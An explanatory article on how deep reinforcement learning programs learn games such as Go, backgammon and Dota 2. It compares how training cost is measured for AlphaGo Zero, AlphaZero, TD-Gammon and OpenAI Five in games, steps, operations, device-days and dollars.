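# Sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning and the computing cost of competitive game play

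## How a program learns a game by playing it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. In deep reinforcement learning, the program stores what it learns in a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training changes a little at a time. Much of the research has been on games. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) lists backgammon, checkers, chess, Atari video games, Go, poker and StarCraft among the games in which machines have reached the highest level of play.

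Programs that learned to play well by reinforcement usually did so after more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime. Researchers call the playing strength that a program reaches per game its *sample efficiency*, and by that measure deep reinforcement learning has mostly done badly. The reasons lie in what a program can learn from a single game. In Go, the best-documented case, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other.

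### One game of Go

On 13 March 2016, Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go professional with 18 international titles, played the fourth game of a five-game match against AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind. He had lost the first three games. He played white in the fourth and won when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves (American Go E-Journal, 2016).

AlphaGo is the *agent*, the program that chooses actions and learns from their results. An *environment step* is one action by the agent together with the game's response, here one black stone and Lee's reply, so AlphaGo took about 90 steps in the game. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action. In Go, the possible actions are playing on one of up to 361 points or passing. The *reward* is the number the game returns. Plaat gives the usual convention for such games: +1 for a win, −1 for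 a loss, and 0 at every position before the end. Under this convention, AlphaGo would have received 0 at every step of Game 4 except the last, when it would have received −1.

A *value* is a prediction of the final result from the current position. In game 4, AlphaGo's value was wrong when the program made a mistake at move 79, in reply to a move by Lee that had impressed the commentators. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the value network's output was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). The value took eight moves to reflect the mistake, and the game ended 93 moves after that.

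### Learning from labels and learning from results

Supervised learning trains a network on pairs of an input and its correct answer (a label), and each pair determines the direction in which the network changes. *Imitation learning* applies this to games. The input is a position, the label is the move an expert made there, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to that move. Used this way, Lee's side of game 4 would supply 90 labels.

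A reinforcement learner gets no labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, lists three further difficulties: the reward may arrive long after the decision that earned it, the agent has to explore because it does not know which actions are good, and its actions determine what data it sees next, so the data change whenever its policy does. From game 4 it would get a reward of −1, which applies equally to AlphaGo's good moves in the first half of the game and to move 79, the mistake that the commentators could point to.

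Working out which actions caused a loss is the *credit assignment* problem, and the crude solution is to average over many games. Suppose one move in a given position wins 50 per cent of games and another wins 45 per cent. The result of a single game is close to a coin toss, so a learner that sees only results needs about 800 games with each move, or 1,600 in total, before the gap is twice its standard error.

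Value estimates make this more efficient. In temporal-difference learning, the agent doesn't wait for the end of the game but shifts the value of the position it has just left towards the value of the position it has reached after each move. For a game with no reward before the end, the rule in Plaat's textbook reduces to V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)], where s is the old position, s′ the new one and α a small number that sets the size of the shift. Over repeated games, the drop at move 87 would spread back, position by position, towards move 79. The method depends on the quality of these value estimates, though, and they also have to come from games.

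Labels record what an expert did, which may not be the best move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), point out that expert data are often expensive or unreliable, and that even good data may limit how well a program trained on them can play.

### Three arrangements

Most game-playing systems combine these ingredients in one of three ways.

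An agent can learn from reward without search. Its network picks each move directly, and training adjusts the network using the results of its games, often with the help of a value estimate. The agent only needs to be able to play the game, so nobody has to write down the rules in a form it can use for planning. However, learning this way takes many games. Plaat notes that policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to good results, can have low sample efficiency in large problems because they need many samples before the reward information becomes reliable.

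Some programs combine self-play with tree search. In *self-play*, the agent generates its training games by playing copies of itself, so its opponent is always as strong as it is. In *tree search*, it examines possible continuations before it moves, which requires the rules or a simulator that can compute the position after a given move. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) is the standard example of this combination.

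Expert-guided training uses games by strong players. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan, a version of AlphaGo, in stages. A policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through policy-gradient reinforcement learning. A separate value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy played against itself. During matches, a tree search combined the two networks. Other systems rely less on expert play, for instance as a source of starting positions or through a penalty for straying too far from human play.

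The categories overlap. AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo, used the same learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but began with supervised learning on human games and used hand-built input features. A program trained "from scratch" also starts with some knowledge of the game. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero used no human games but was given the rules, a scoring method, an input format matched to the grid of the board, and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning under rotation and reflection.

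### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with weights θ. Its input is a board position s, given as the stones of both players over the last eight positions plus the colour to move. Its first output, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Its second output, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move. The weights start at random values, so the program plays its first games at random.

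At every turn the program searches from the current position. It runs 1,600 *simulations*, each a single pass down a growing tree of continuations. At each position on the way down, the simulation follows the move with the largest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that deserve a look:

U = k · P · √(total visits to the position's moves) / (1 + N)

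Here P is the probability that the network gave the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Early simulations tend to try moves with a high P. As N grows, the bonus shrinks, and further visits depend more on the move's results. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the resulting v goes into the average Q of every move along the path. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search.

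The program then chooses a move using the *search probabilities*, π, which are the share of simulations that went through each move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks at random in proportion to π to keep the games varied. After that, it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities at the top of the tree so that any legal move has some chance of being tried.

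The program stores s and π for every position. The game ends when both sides pass, when one side's estimated chance of winning falls below a resignation threshold, or at 722 moves. Each stored position then receives a third entry, z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise.

Training runs alongside the games. The system draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts θ to reduce the loss

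l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. A 70 per cent chance of winning corresponds to v = 0.4, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. If the player to move loses, the squared error is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96; if the player wins, it is 0.36. If the player to move wins 70 per cent of such positions, 0.4 is the prediction with the smallest average squared error, so v can serve as an estimate of the winning chance.

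The term −π·log p is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities, π, and the network's own, p. It is the sum over all moves of π times the logarithm of p, with the sign reversed. Suppose that 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations went through one move and 400 through another, so that π is 0.75 and 0.25. A network that gave those moves probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 would have a loss of about 0.87, using natural logarithms. A network that gave them 0.75 and 0.25 would have a loss of about 0.56, the lowest possible for this π.

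In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and c is a constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. The term discourages large weights, which reduces the risk that the network fits chance patterns in its training positions that don't hold in others.

After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it takes over generating the training games, and the cycle repeats with a better network in the search.

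The network improves mainly by closing the gap between p and π. A search that starts from the network's probabilities usually finds much stronger moves than those probabilities alone would, so training on π brings the network closer to what the search found. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of policy iteration, an older method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it. A 180-move game yields one result, as it would for any reinforcement learner, but the search also produces 180 sets of probabilities to use as training labels. The result, z, provides an independent check because it comes from the rules of Go and does not depend on the network's evaluation of the position. Each set of probabilities takes 1,600 simulations to produce, however, and a count of games does not include that computation.

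### Measuring strength

To follow progress, researchers need a scale. Most use Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

probability that a beats b = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of b − rating of a)/400))

With a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and the formula gives the stronger player a 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 76 per cent, chance of winning. Silver and colleagues put it at 75 per cent. Their paper prints the formula with base e, which would give 62 per cent, so they must have used base 10. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and a rating of 3,000 in one pool of players can't be compared with 3,000 in another.

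The final AlphaGo Zero, trained in a longer run of 40 days, had a rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master. The gap of 327 points corresponds to 87 expected wins in 100 games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 in a separate match with much longer thinking times. Ratings based on self-play alone were unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals to anchor the scale to human play.

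"Competitive" can mean very different levels of play. Go amateurs rise through kyu grades and then amateur dan grades, and professionals have separate dan grades from 1 to 9. Earlier programs that learned Go by self-play, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, reached a weak amateur level. Plaat writes that the best programs before AlphaGo had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and that experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least a decade away. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee, a 9-dan professional, 4–1 in March 2016. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called Lee the best player of the last decade.

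Both opponents were professionals, but the two versions of the program are 595 Elo points apart, so the later one should win about 97 of 100 games against the earlier one. In January 2017, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. After that, the only informative test of a stronger program was a match against AlphaGo Master itself. A claim that a method reaches competitive play on a small budget therefore means little unless the opponent is specified.

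### How many games

The first AlphaGo Zero run lasted about three days. The program played 4.9 million games against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Lee had probably played around 50,000 games in his life, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a paper on what human learning could teach AI research. Others have repeated this estimate, including the 2024 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It is on the high side, since it comes to five or six games every day for 25 years. Official records are far shorter, so nearly all of the 50,000 would have to be practice and informal games. Rin Kaiho, a professional since 1955, became the first Japanese player to reach 2,000 official games only in 2004, according to Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2004* (2004). The Korean veteran Seo Bongsoo had played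 2,792 games, with 1,753 wins and 1,039 losses, when Asia Business Daily published *Behind the Monumental 1,000 Wins Lies Hundreds of Defeats*.

Taken at face value, the estimate means that AlphaGo Zero played about a hundred games for each one of Lee's.

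## How training cost is measured and compared

The comparison with Lee is based on the number of games, which is only one of the units researchers use to measure a training run. The table below gives AlphaGo Zero's three-day run in ten of these units. Silver and colleagues published the duration and the numbers of games and updates, and the other figures are calculated. The calculations for environment steps, network evaluations and floating-point operations assume 200 moves per game, because the average length is unpublished.

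| Unit | AlphaGo Zero's three-day run |
|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 3 days |
| Network updates | 700,000 |
| Games | 4.9 million |
| Environment steps (moves) | about 980 million |
| Training examples | 1.4 billion |
| Network evaluations in self-play | about 1.6 trillion |
| Floating-point operations in self-play | about 2.7 × 10²² |
| Device-days | 6,000 to 19,000 TPU-days |
| Money | about $3 million at March 2018 rental prices |
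| Simulated time, at tournament pace | about 2,200 years |

Quoting three days or 700,000 updates makes the run look small, while quoting 2,200 years makes it look enormous. The number of network evaluations comes from multiplying 4.9 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations, since a simulation normally evaluates one position. Games of 250 moves would bring it to about 2 trillion. The true figure for any given game length is slightly lower, because simulations that reach the end of a game are scored by the rules and need no evaluation.

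### Games, steps, frames and simulated years

Games are easy to count, but the count doesn't reflect their length or the computing behind each move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes the program KataGo, which was trained on fewer than 30 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual hardware for neural networks). KataGo played 4.2 million games, nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero.

Counting environment steps accounts for the length of games. Against Lee, AlphaGo took a step only on its own turns, but in self-play the agent makes every move, so a 200-move game has 200 steps. The computation per step still depends on the network. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks of several sizes on a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. By their formula, a step took about 4,000 arithmetic operations with the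 smallest network and 1.1 billion with the largest.

Some researchers measure training on video games in frames, the still images that make up the moving picture. Atari games show 60 frames a second, and agents usually repeat each chosen action for several frames, a practice called *frame skip*. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), the agent trained for 100,000 steps, each an action repeated for four frames, which makes 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Comparing one paper's steps directly with another's frames is therefore likely to give a result that is wrong by a factor of four.

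Simulated years convert frames into playing time at normal speed. A year of Atari is about 1.9 billion frames, or 470 million steps with a frame skip of four. Go has no built-in clock, so the conversion depends on the assumed pace. If both players used the full two hours they were each allowed in AlphaGo Zero's matches, 4.9 million games would take about 2,200 years. At the 0.4 seconds a move that AlphaGo Zero took in training, they would take about 12 years. The first figure does not measure the amount of computing, and the second gives the total time the program spent searching but leaves out how much hardware each search used.

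### Updates, examples and the replay ratio

A *training example* is one stored position used once to adjust the network. A *network update* is one adjustment of the weights, calculated from a batch of examples. AlphaGo Zero made 700,000 updates with batches of 2,048, for a total of 1.4 billion examples, and used each position about one and a half times on average. A count of updates doesn't include the batch size, and with batches of 32 the same number of updates would have used one sixty-fourth as many examples.

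The *replay ratio* is the number of network updates per environment step. *Symmetric Replay Training* (2023) notes that some researchers call it the update-to-data ratio. According to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), DQN, the DeepMind agent that first made deep reinforcement learning work well on Atari, had a replay ratio of 0.25, or one update for every four steps. Some later agents designed for sample efficiency had a ratio of 1, and researchers have since raised it to 16.

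AlphaGo Zero's ratio was about 0.0007, or one update for every 1,400 moves, while the agent in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* had a ratio of 1. Comparing these ratios exaggerates the difference because AlphaGo Zero used much larger batches. It trained on 1.5 examples per step, while the other agent, with batches of 32, trained on 32.

An agent with a high replay ratio learns more from each game step but uses more computation per step, while a low ratio shifts the computation toward running the game. In the Atari experiments of *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), every agent made the same number of updates, and the researchers dropped the two settings with the lowest replay ratios because generating so many steps was impractical.

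### Operations, device-days and the four TPUs

A *network evaluation*, or forward pass, computes the network's output for one position. Counting evaluations includes the computation used for search, which counting games or steps leaves out, but it doesn't account for network size.

A *floating-point operation* (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero's network had 20 blocks, each with two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the board. Each layer stored 256 numbers, called channels, for every point, and its filters covered 3 by 3 points, so it had 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. Hilton and colleagues count two operations per weight at each position of the filter, and a Go board has 361 points, so a layer takes about 426 million operations. Forty layers take 17 billion operations per evaluation, and 1.6 trillion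 evaluations take about 2.7 × 10²².

Another estimate supports this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that AlphaGo Zero's self-play took 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per move, or 34 billion per simulation. That is twice 17 billion, which fits the 40-block network DeepMind used in the longer, 40-day run.

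Operation counts do not include the time processors spend waiting for data. They also usually do not account for numerical precision, although 16-bit arithmetic uses fewer computing resources than 32-bit. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind the research organisation's database of notable AI models, does not adjust for precision.

A *device-day* is one processor of a named type running for one day. DeepMind used TPUs (tensor processing units), Google's chips for neural networks, to generate AlphaGo Zero's training games. Silver and colleagues did not publish how many, but they did report that each search took about 0.4 seconds. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) uses this figure and an average of 211 moves a game to estimate that 1,595 machines ran for three days. At four TPUs per machine, that is 6,380 TPUs, or about 19,000 TPU-days. Another blog post, Modern Descartes'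 *AlphaGo Zero*, estimates only about 2,000 TPUs, or 6,000 TPU-days, even though it assumes 250 moves a game. The estimates differ mainly because the 2018 post assumes that a search took 0.4 seconds on a four-TPU machine, while Modern Descartes assumes it took that long on a single TPU.

People often cite a much smaller figure for the training hardware. MIRI (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs" and, in the same sentence, that it became superhuman after three days of self-play. Both statements are correct, but the trained program used the four TPUs to play its matches. At 0.4 seconds a move, a four-TPU machine would make 648,000 moves in three days, enough for about 3,200 games, whereas training required 4.9 million games. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a thread on a computer Go mailing list, quoted a message that put the training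 hardware at thousands of TPUs. The network updates ran on separate hardware, 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers.

Wall-clock time is the elapsed time of a run. It doesn't show how many devices worked in parallel, and it combines the speed of the game with the speed of the learning algorithm, so a slow simulator can make an efficient algorithm look slow. Measuring the two separately shows when this has happened. *FlashSAC* (2026), a robot-control study, measured the time spent simulating the environment and storing its data separately from the time spent choosing actions and updating the network.

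### Putting different systems on one scale

Two programs are rarely trained with the same network, on the same type of processor and in the same year, so researchers convert their training costs to a common unit. Several conversions are in use, but none works for every pair of systems.

Wu weighted each evaluation by network size. The number of weights per layer in a convolutional network grows with the square of the number of channels, so he took the computation per evaluation to be proportional to b × c², where b is the number of blocks and c the number of channels. This product is 55,296 for KataGo's first network, which had 6 blocks and 96 channels, and 1,310,720 for its last, which had 20 blocks and 256 channels. An evaluation by the first network therefore counts as about one twenty-fourth of one by the last.

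Wu called this measure crude. It assumes that small networks use a GPU as efficiently as large ones, and he applied it only to self-play, not to the updates. The inputs for rival programs were also rough. For ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's method, he estimated the number of evaluations from the average length of a sample of games, then subtracted 20 per cent for positions that the search could look up instead of evaluating again. For Leela Zero, a volunteer project, he interpolated some data that were no longer online.

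Counting weights without considering how often the network uses them would be a worse measure. In one set of experiments by Hilton and colleagues, the last layer would have held 16 to 90 per cent of the weights but accounted for at most 2 per cent of the operations.

Size weighting does not cover learning, which also needs a backward pass, the calculation of how each weight should change. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, used a measure called forward-equivalent cost:

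cost = forward passes + 3 × backward passes

One study compared an AlphaGo Zero-style learner with one that looks only one move ahead. Both collected the same number of positions and made the same number of updates, so they would tie on either measure. But the strongest search-based agent used 512 evaluations to choose a move, while the one-move-ahead learner used at most 7 in Connect Four and 49 in Hex on a 7 by 7 board.

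The weight of 3 follows a convention, used by Hilton and colleagues and by Epoch AI, of counting a backward pass as two forward passes. For AlphaGo Zero, the choice between 2 and 3 hardly matters, since the updates take less than half a per cent as much computation as self-play either way. For an agent with a replay ratio of 16 and batches of 32, nearly all the computation is in the updates, so using 2 instead of 3 lowers the total by nearly a third. Boige and colleagues warn that their measure is not elapsed time and leaves out some work, such as building the search trees.

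When a paper reports only the hardware and training time, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the run achieved, called utilisation. In one example, OpenAI trained an image model for roughly 2,500 GPU-days on the V100, a 2017 Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30 per cent utilisation, the estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent, and assuming 50 would give 1.35 × 10²². Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations directly when it has enough information. Across 23 systems, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

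Dollar prices let researchers combine different kinds of hardware into one total. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* used the March 2018 rental rate of $6.50 per TPU-hour, at which an outsider would have paid about $3.0 million for the three-day run and about $35 million for the 40-day run. The rate probably included a profit for Google, so DeepMind's own cost was presumably lower, and a different year's rate would change the totals. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts AlphaGo Zero in the low millions of dollars, which is consistent with the price of the shorter run but about a tenth of the price of the longer one. Dollar estimates for recent systems are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, the starting figure for the most expensive run of 2025 is $380 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

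### How two methods change places

One method can be more sample-efficient than another but less compute-efficient. In the invented example below, two methods use the same network and learn to win half their games against the same opponent. Each update uses 32 positions, and training on one position takes as much compute as three evaluations.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps needed | 1 million | 20 million |
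| Replay ratio | 8 | 0.125 |
| Evaluations to choose actions | 1 million | 20 million |
| Cost of updates, in evaluations | 768 million | 240 million |
| Total if the simulator is free | 769 million | 260 million |
| Total if a simulator step costs 100 evaluations | 869 million | 2,260 million |

Method A is 20 times as sample-efficient as Method B, but Method B is about three times as compute-efficient when the game takes almost no computation to run, as with a board game. When a step of the game takes more computation than about 27 evaluations, Method A is more efficient on both measures.

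Hilton and colleagues express the same idea as a formula, total cost ∝ (N + Nₑ) × E, where E is the number of environment steps, N is the size of the agent's network, and Nₑ is the size of a network that would cost as much per step as the simulator. Ranking methods by sample efficiency alone ignores the network's cost.

Such reversals happen in practice. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared three algorithms on simulated robot tasks. PPO, which learns from fresh experience and soon discards it, had lower sample efficiency than SAC and TD-MPC2, which store and reuse theirs. But PPO often reached strong scores in less wall-clock time because it collected experience from 2,048 copies of the simulator at once. The researchers ran SAC and TD-MPC2 in their default configurations and caution that part of the gap may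 come from the set-up.

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because every method trained for the same number of steps, 10 million. An agent that planned with a learned model of its environment took longer to reach high scores than MR.Q, a simpler method that does not plan.

Better sample efficiency can also make up for slower processing. In *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026), a new type of network called SPAN processed fewer steps per second than a standard one, but it reached the target score in a similar or shorter time in most environments because it needed fewer steps.

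### What published bills leave out

The training cost reported in a paper usually covers only the successful run. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the common practice as counting the operations needed to train the final version of a system.

**Tuning.** DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. Before the 40-day run, it tuned them again with the network from the three-day run. The game counts for the three-day run (4.9 million) and the 40-day run (29 million) each exclude the earlier run used for tuning.

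Testing an agent takes computation and game play beyond what training uses. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run included 280,000 games in the 400-game matches that tested each new network. These games took about 90 billion network evaluations, in addition to the 1.6 trillion used for self-play. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, the final evaluation lasted 125,000 steps, longer than the 100,000 steps of training that give the Atari 100k benchmark its name.

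**Failed runs.** *Agile Reinforcement Learning* accounts for failed runs by dividing the time a successful run takes by the share of runs that succeed. If a run takes an hour and one in ten succeeds, the expected training time is ten hours. On a simulated hopping robot, the standard network reached half the target score in only 10 per cent of runs and never reached the higher thresholds, so its expected training time for those was infinite.

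The sample-efficiency chart in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training software-writing agents, counts only newly collected attempts, although the method also reruns parts of old ones. The paper reports a total of 321 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, of which the reruns took 133.

**Test-time compute.** Two programs that took the same compute to train can need very different amounts to run. In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo Fan played on 176 GPUs and AlphaGo Zero on four TPUs. Rating programs at an equal number of simulations favours those with larger networks, because each of their simulations takes more compute. Wu pointed out that his comparison favoured Leela Zero for this reason, and he ran separate matches against ELF OpenGo with equal thinking time.

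The training computation counted for an expert-guided program leaves out the years people spent playing the human games it learns from. The same goes for games played by other programs. Leela Zero trained partly on data from ELF OpenGo's networks, and Wu didn't try to include the computation used to produce those data in Leela Zero's total.

### Databases and reporting rules

Papers often omit the computing used even for the final training run. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models, of which only 16.5 per cent gave the number of GPUs and 24.2 per cent the type. The study also included a survey of authors, covering 312 papers. The authors could supply GPU-hours for 281 of these, but 88.6 per cent of those 281 papers did not report the figure.

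*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) tried to estimate how much computing each of 240 papers that mentioned GPUs had used, based on a manual review. The papers reported different details, such as a duration in one and a number of runs in another, so converting them to GPU-hours would have required extra assumptions. The study instead used the largest hardware configuration each paper mentioned, which measures the hardware a team had rather than how much computing it used.

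Some conferences now require a checklist on computing resources, which includes whether the whole project needed more computing than the published experiments. Authors can answer yes without giving a number. The checklist in *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026), for example, acknowledges preliminary experiments but leaves them out of the totals. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, made a compute reporting form mandatory for its 2026 papers as a pilot, and did not show the answers to reviewers. On this form, teams that made several training runs report only the final model, so the other runs are left out, as they are from published training costs.

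Regulators also need such figures, because the EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties. The European Commission (2025) guidelines let developers estimate this compute from hardware or from the model's architecture. Developers must keep records of their method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives the permitted error as 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues found a larger average gap between the two methods, and proposed requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean.

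The Act does not apply to Go programs, but Erben and colleagues used AlphaGo Zero as a test case for what counts toward the total. They concluded that self-play counts, because the program generated its training positions with its own current network, and those positions would be much less useful for training a different network.

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database an error band of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The figure of 2.7 × 10²² for AlphaGo Zero would probably belong in the narrowest band, since the main unknown is the length of a game. Two systems whose estimates differ by less than a factor of 3 may therefore have used the same amount of compute.

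For reinforcement learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists not only operations and hardware but also environment steps, the replay ratio, the batch size, how many times the agent went through each batch of experience, and whether it reused old data. A reader who has this information and the size of the network can calculate most of the other units.

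## What the large training runs consumed

Most of the figures quoted for how much training reinforcement learning needs to learn games come from five systems: TD-Gammon for backgammon, AlphaGo Zero for Go, AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. The board-game programs' developers published the number of games. The simulated years for the video games are estimates from published batch sizes and processing speeds. "Rerun" is a second training run of OpenAI Five's final design.

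| Run | Practice | Hardware | Duration | Result that fixed the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | 300,000 games | 1 workstation | about a month | 13 points behind after 51 games against three leading players |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million games | TPUs, number unpublished | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million games | TPUs, number unpublished | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
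| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 5,064 TPUs | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 5,064 TPUs | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 5,064 TPUs | 34 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero's short run |
| OpenAI Five | tens of thousands of years | about 1,000 to 3,000 GPUs, 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs | 180 days over 10 months | 2–0 against OG, the world champions |
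| Rerun | about 7,000 years by day 42 | 1,024 GPUs, 51,200 CPUs | about 8 weeks | over 98 per cent of games against OpenAI Five |
| AlphaStar | about 1,100 years for each of 12 agents | 384 TPUs, about 1,800 CPUs | 44 days | rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players |

### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network at IBM that learned backgammon by playing itself. At each turn the network scored the position after every legal move, and the program played the move with the best score. The network learned by a variant of the temporal-difference rule that also corrects the predictions for earlier positions, with smaller corrections for positions further back.

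TD-Gammon's reputation rests on two programs. The first took only the number of pieces at each point of the board as input. After 200,000 games it played at a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, which Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games. The second, which came close to the world's best players, also used Neurogammon's hand-made input features, which encode expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade. Version 1.0 of this program lost an average of a quarter of a point per game to three leading players. Version 2.1 was trained on about 1.5 million games and also considered the opponent's replies before moving. It lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. These results don't show that 1.5 million games are enough for world-class backgammon without expert features.

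According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, TD-Gammon played about 300,000 games in a month on one RS/6000 workstation, about three times as many as most masters play in a lifetime. IBM says the network had 30,000 connections. With about 55 moves a game and 20 legal moves to score at each turn, the month's games required about 330 million network evaluations and 2 × 10¹³ operations. This is a low estimate, because early games between near-random players could last thousands of moves. AlphaGo Zero's short run had 16 times as many games as TD-Gammon's month, but its self-play took about a billion times as many operations.

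### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. That was halfway through the short run of 4.9 million games, so it needed fewer games than that to reach AlphaGo Lee's level. AlphaGo Master was a much harder target, rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. To beat it, DeepMind trained a network twice as deep for 40 days. This longer run played six times as many games with a network twice the size, so it used about 12 times the self-play computation of the short run.

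DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go with a program called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the changes. The team dropped the 400-game test matches, updated a single network continuously and halved the search to 800 simulations a move. They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs for self-play and 64 second-generation TPUs for the network updates. AlphaZero's rating passed that of Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. It passed Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, in under two hours, and AlphaGo Lee in eight.

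These times are short because so many processors worked in parallel. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is about 830 TPU-days, or more than two years on one TPU. Self-play for the complete runs took about 1,900 TPU-days for chess, 2,500 for shogi and 7,100 for Go. The chess run played twice as many games as the Go run with about a quarter of the computation, because a search took 40 milliseconds in chess and 200 in Go, and a game of chess has fewer moves.

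The Go figures also help show how much hardware AlphaGo Zero used. At 0.2 seconds a move, 5,000 TPUs that each ran one search at a time would make about 3.1 billion moves in 34 hours, or 146 for each of the 21 million games. That is a plausible length for programs that resign. If each search had occupied four TPUs, the average game would have lasted only 36 moves. AlphaGo Zero's simulations ran at the same speed, a quarter of a millisecond each, so the estimate of 6,000 TPU-days for its short run is more likely than the estimate of 19,000.

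AlphaZero's totals don't include the computation used to tune AlphaGo Zero's search settings, which DeepMind reused for all three games, changing only the amount of random noise.

### OpenAI Five and ten months of changes

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained OpenAI Five by self-play with PPO, without search or human games. To simplify the game, they allowed only 17 of its 117 heroes and left a few decisions, such as the order of purchases, to hand-written scripts.

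On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, which counted as wins. Without them, the rate is 99.0 per cent. Twenty-nine teams beat the program.

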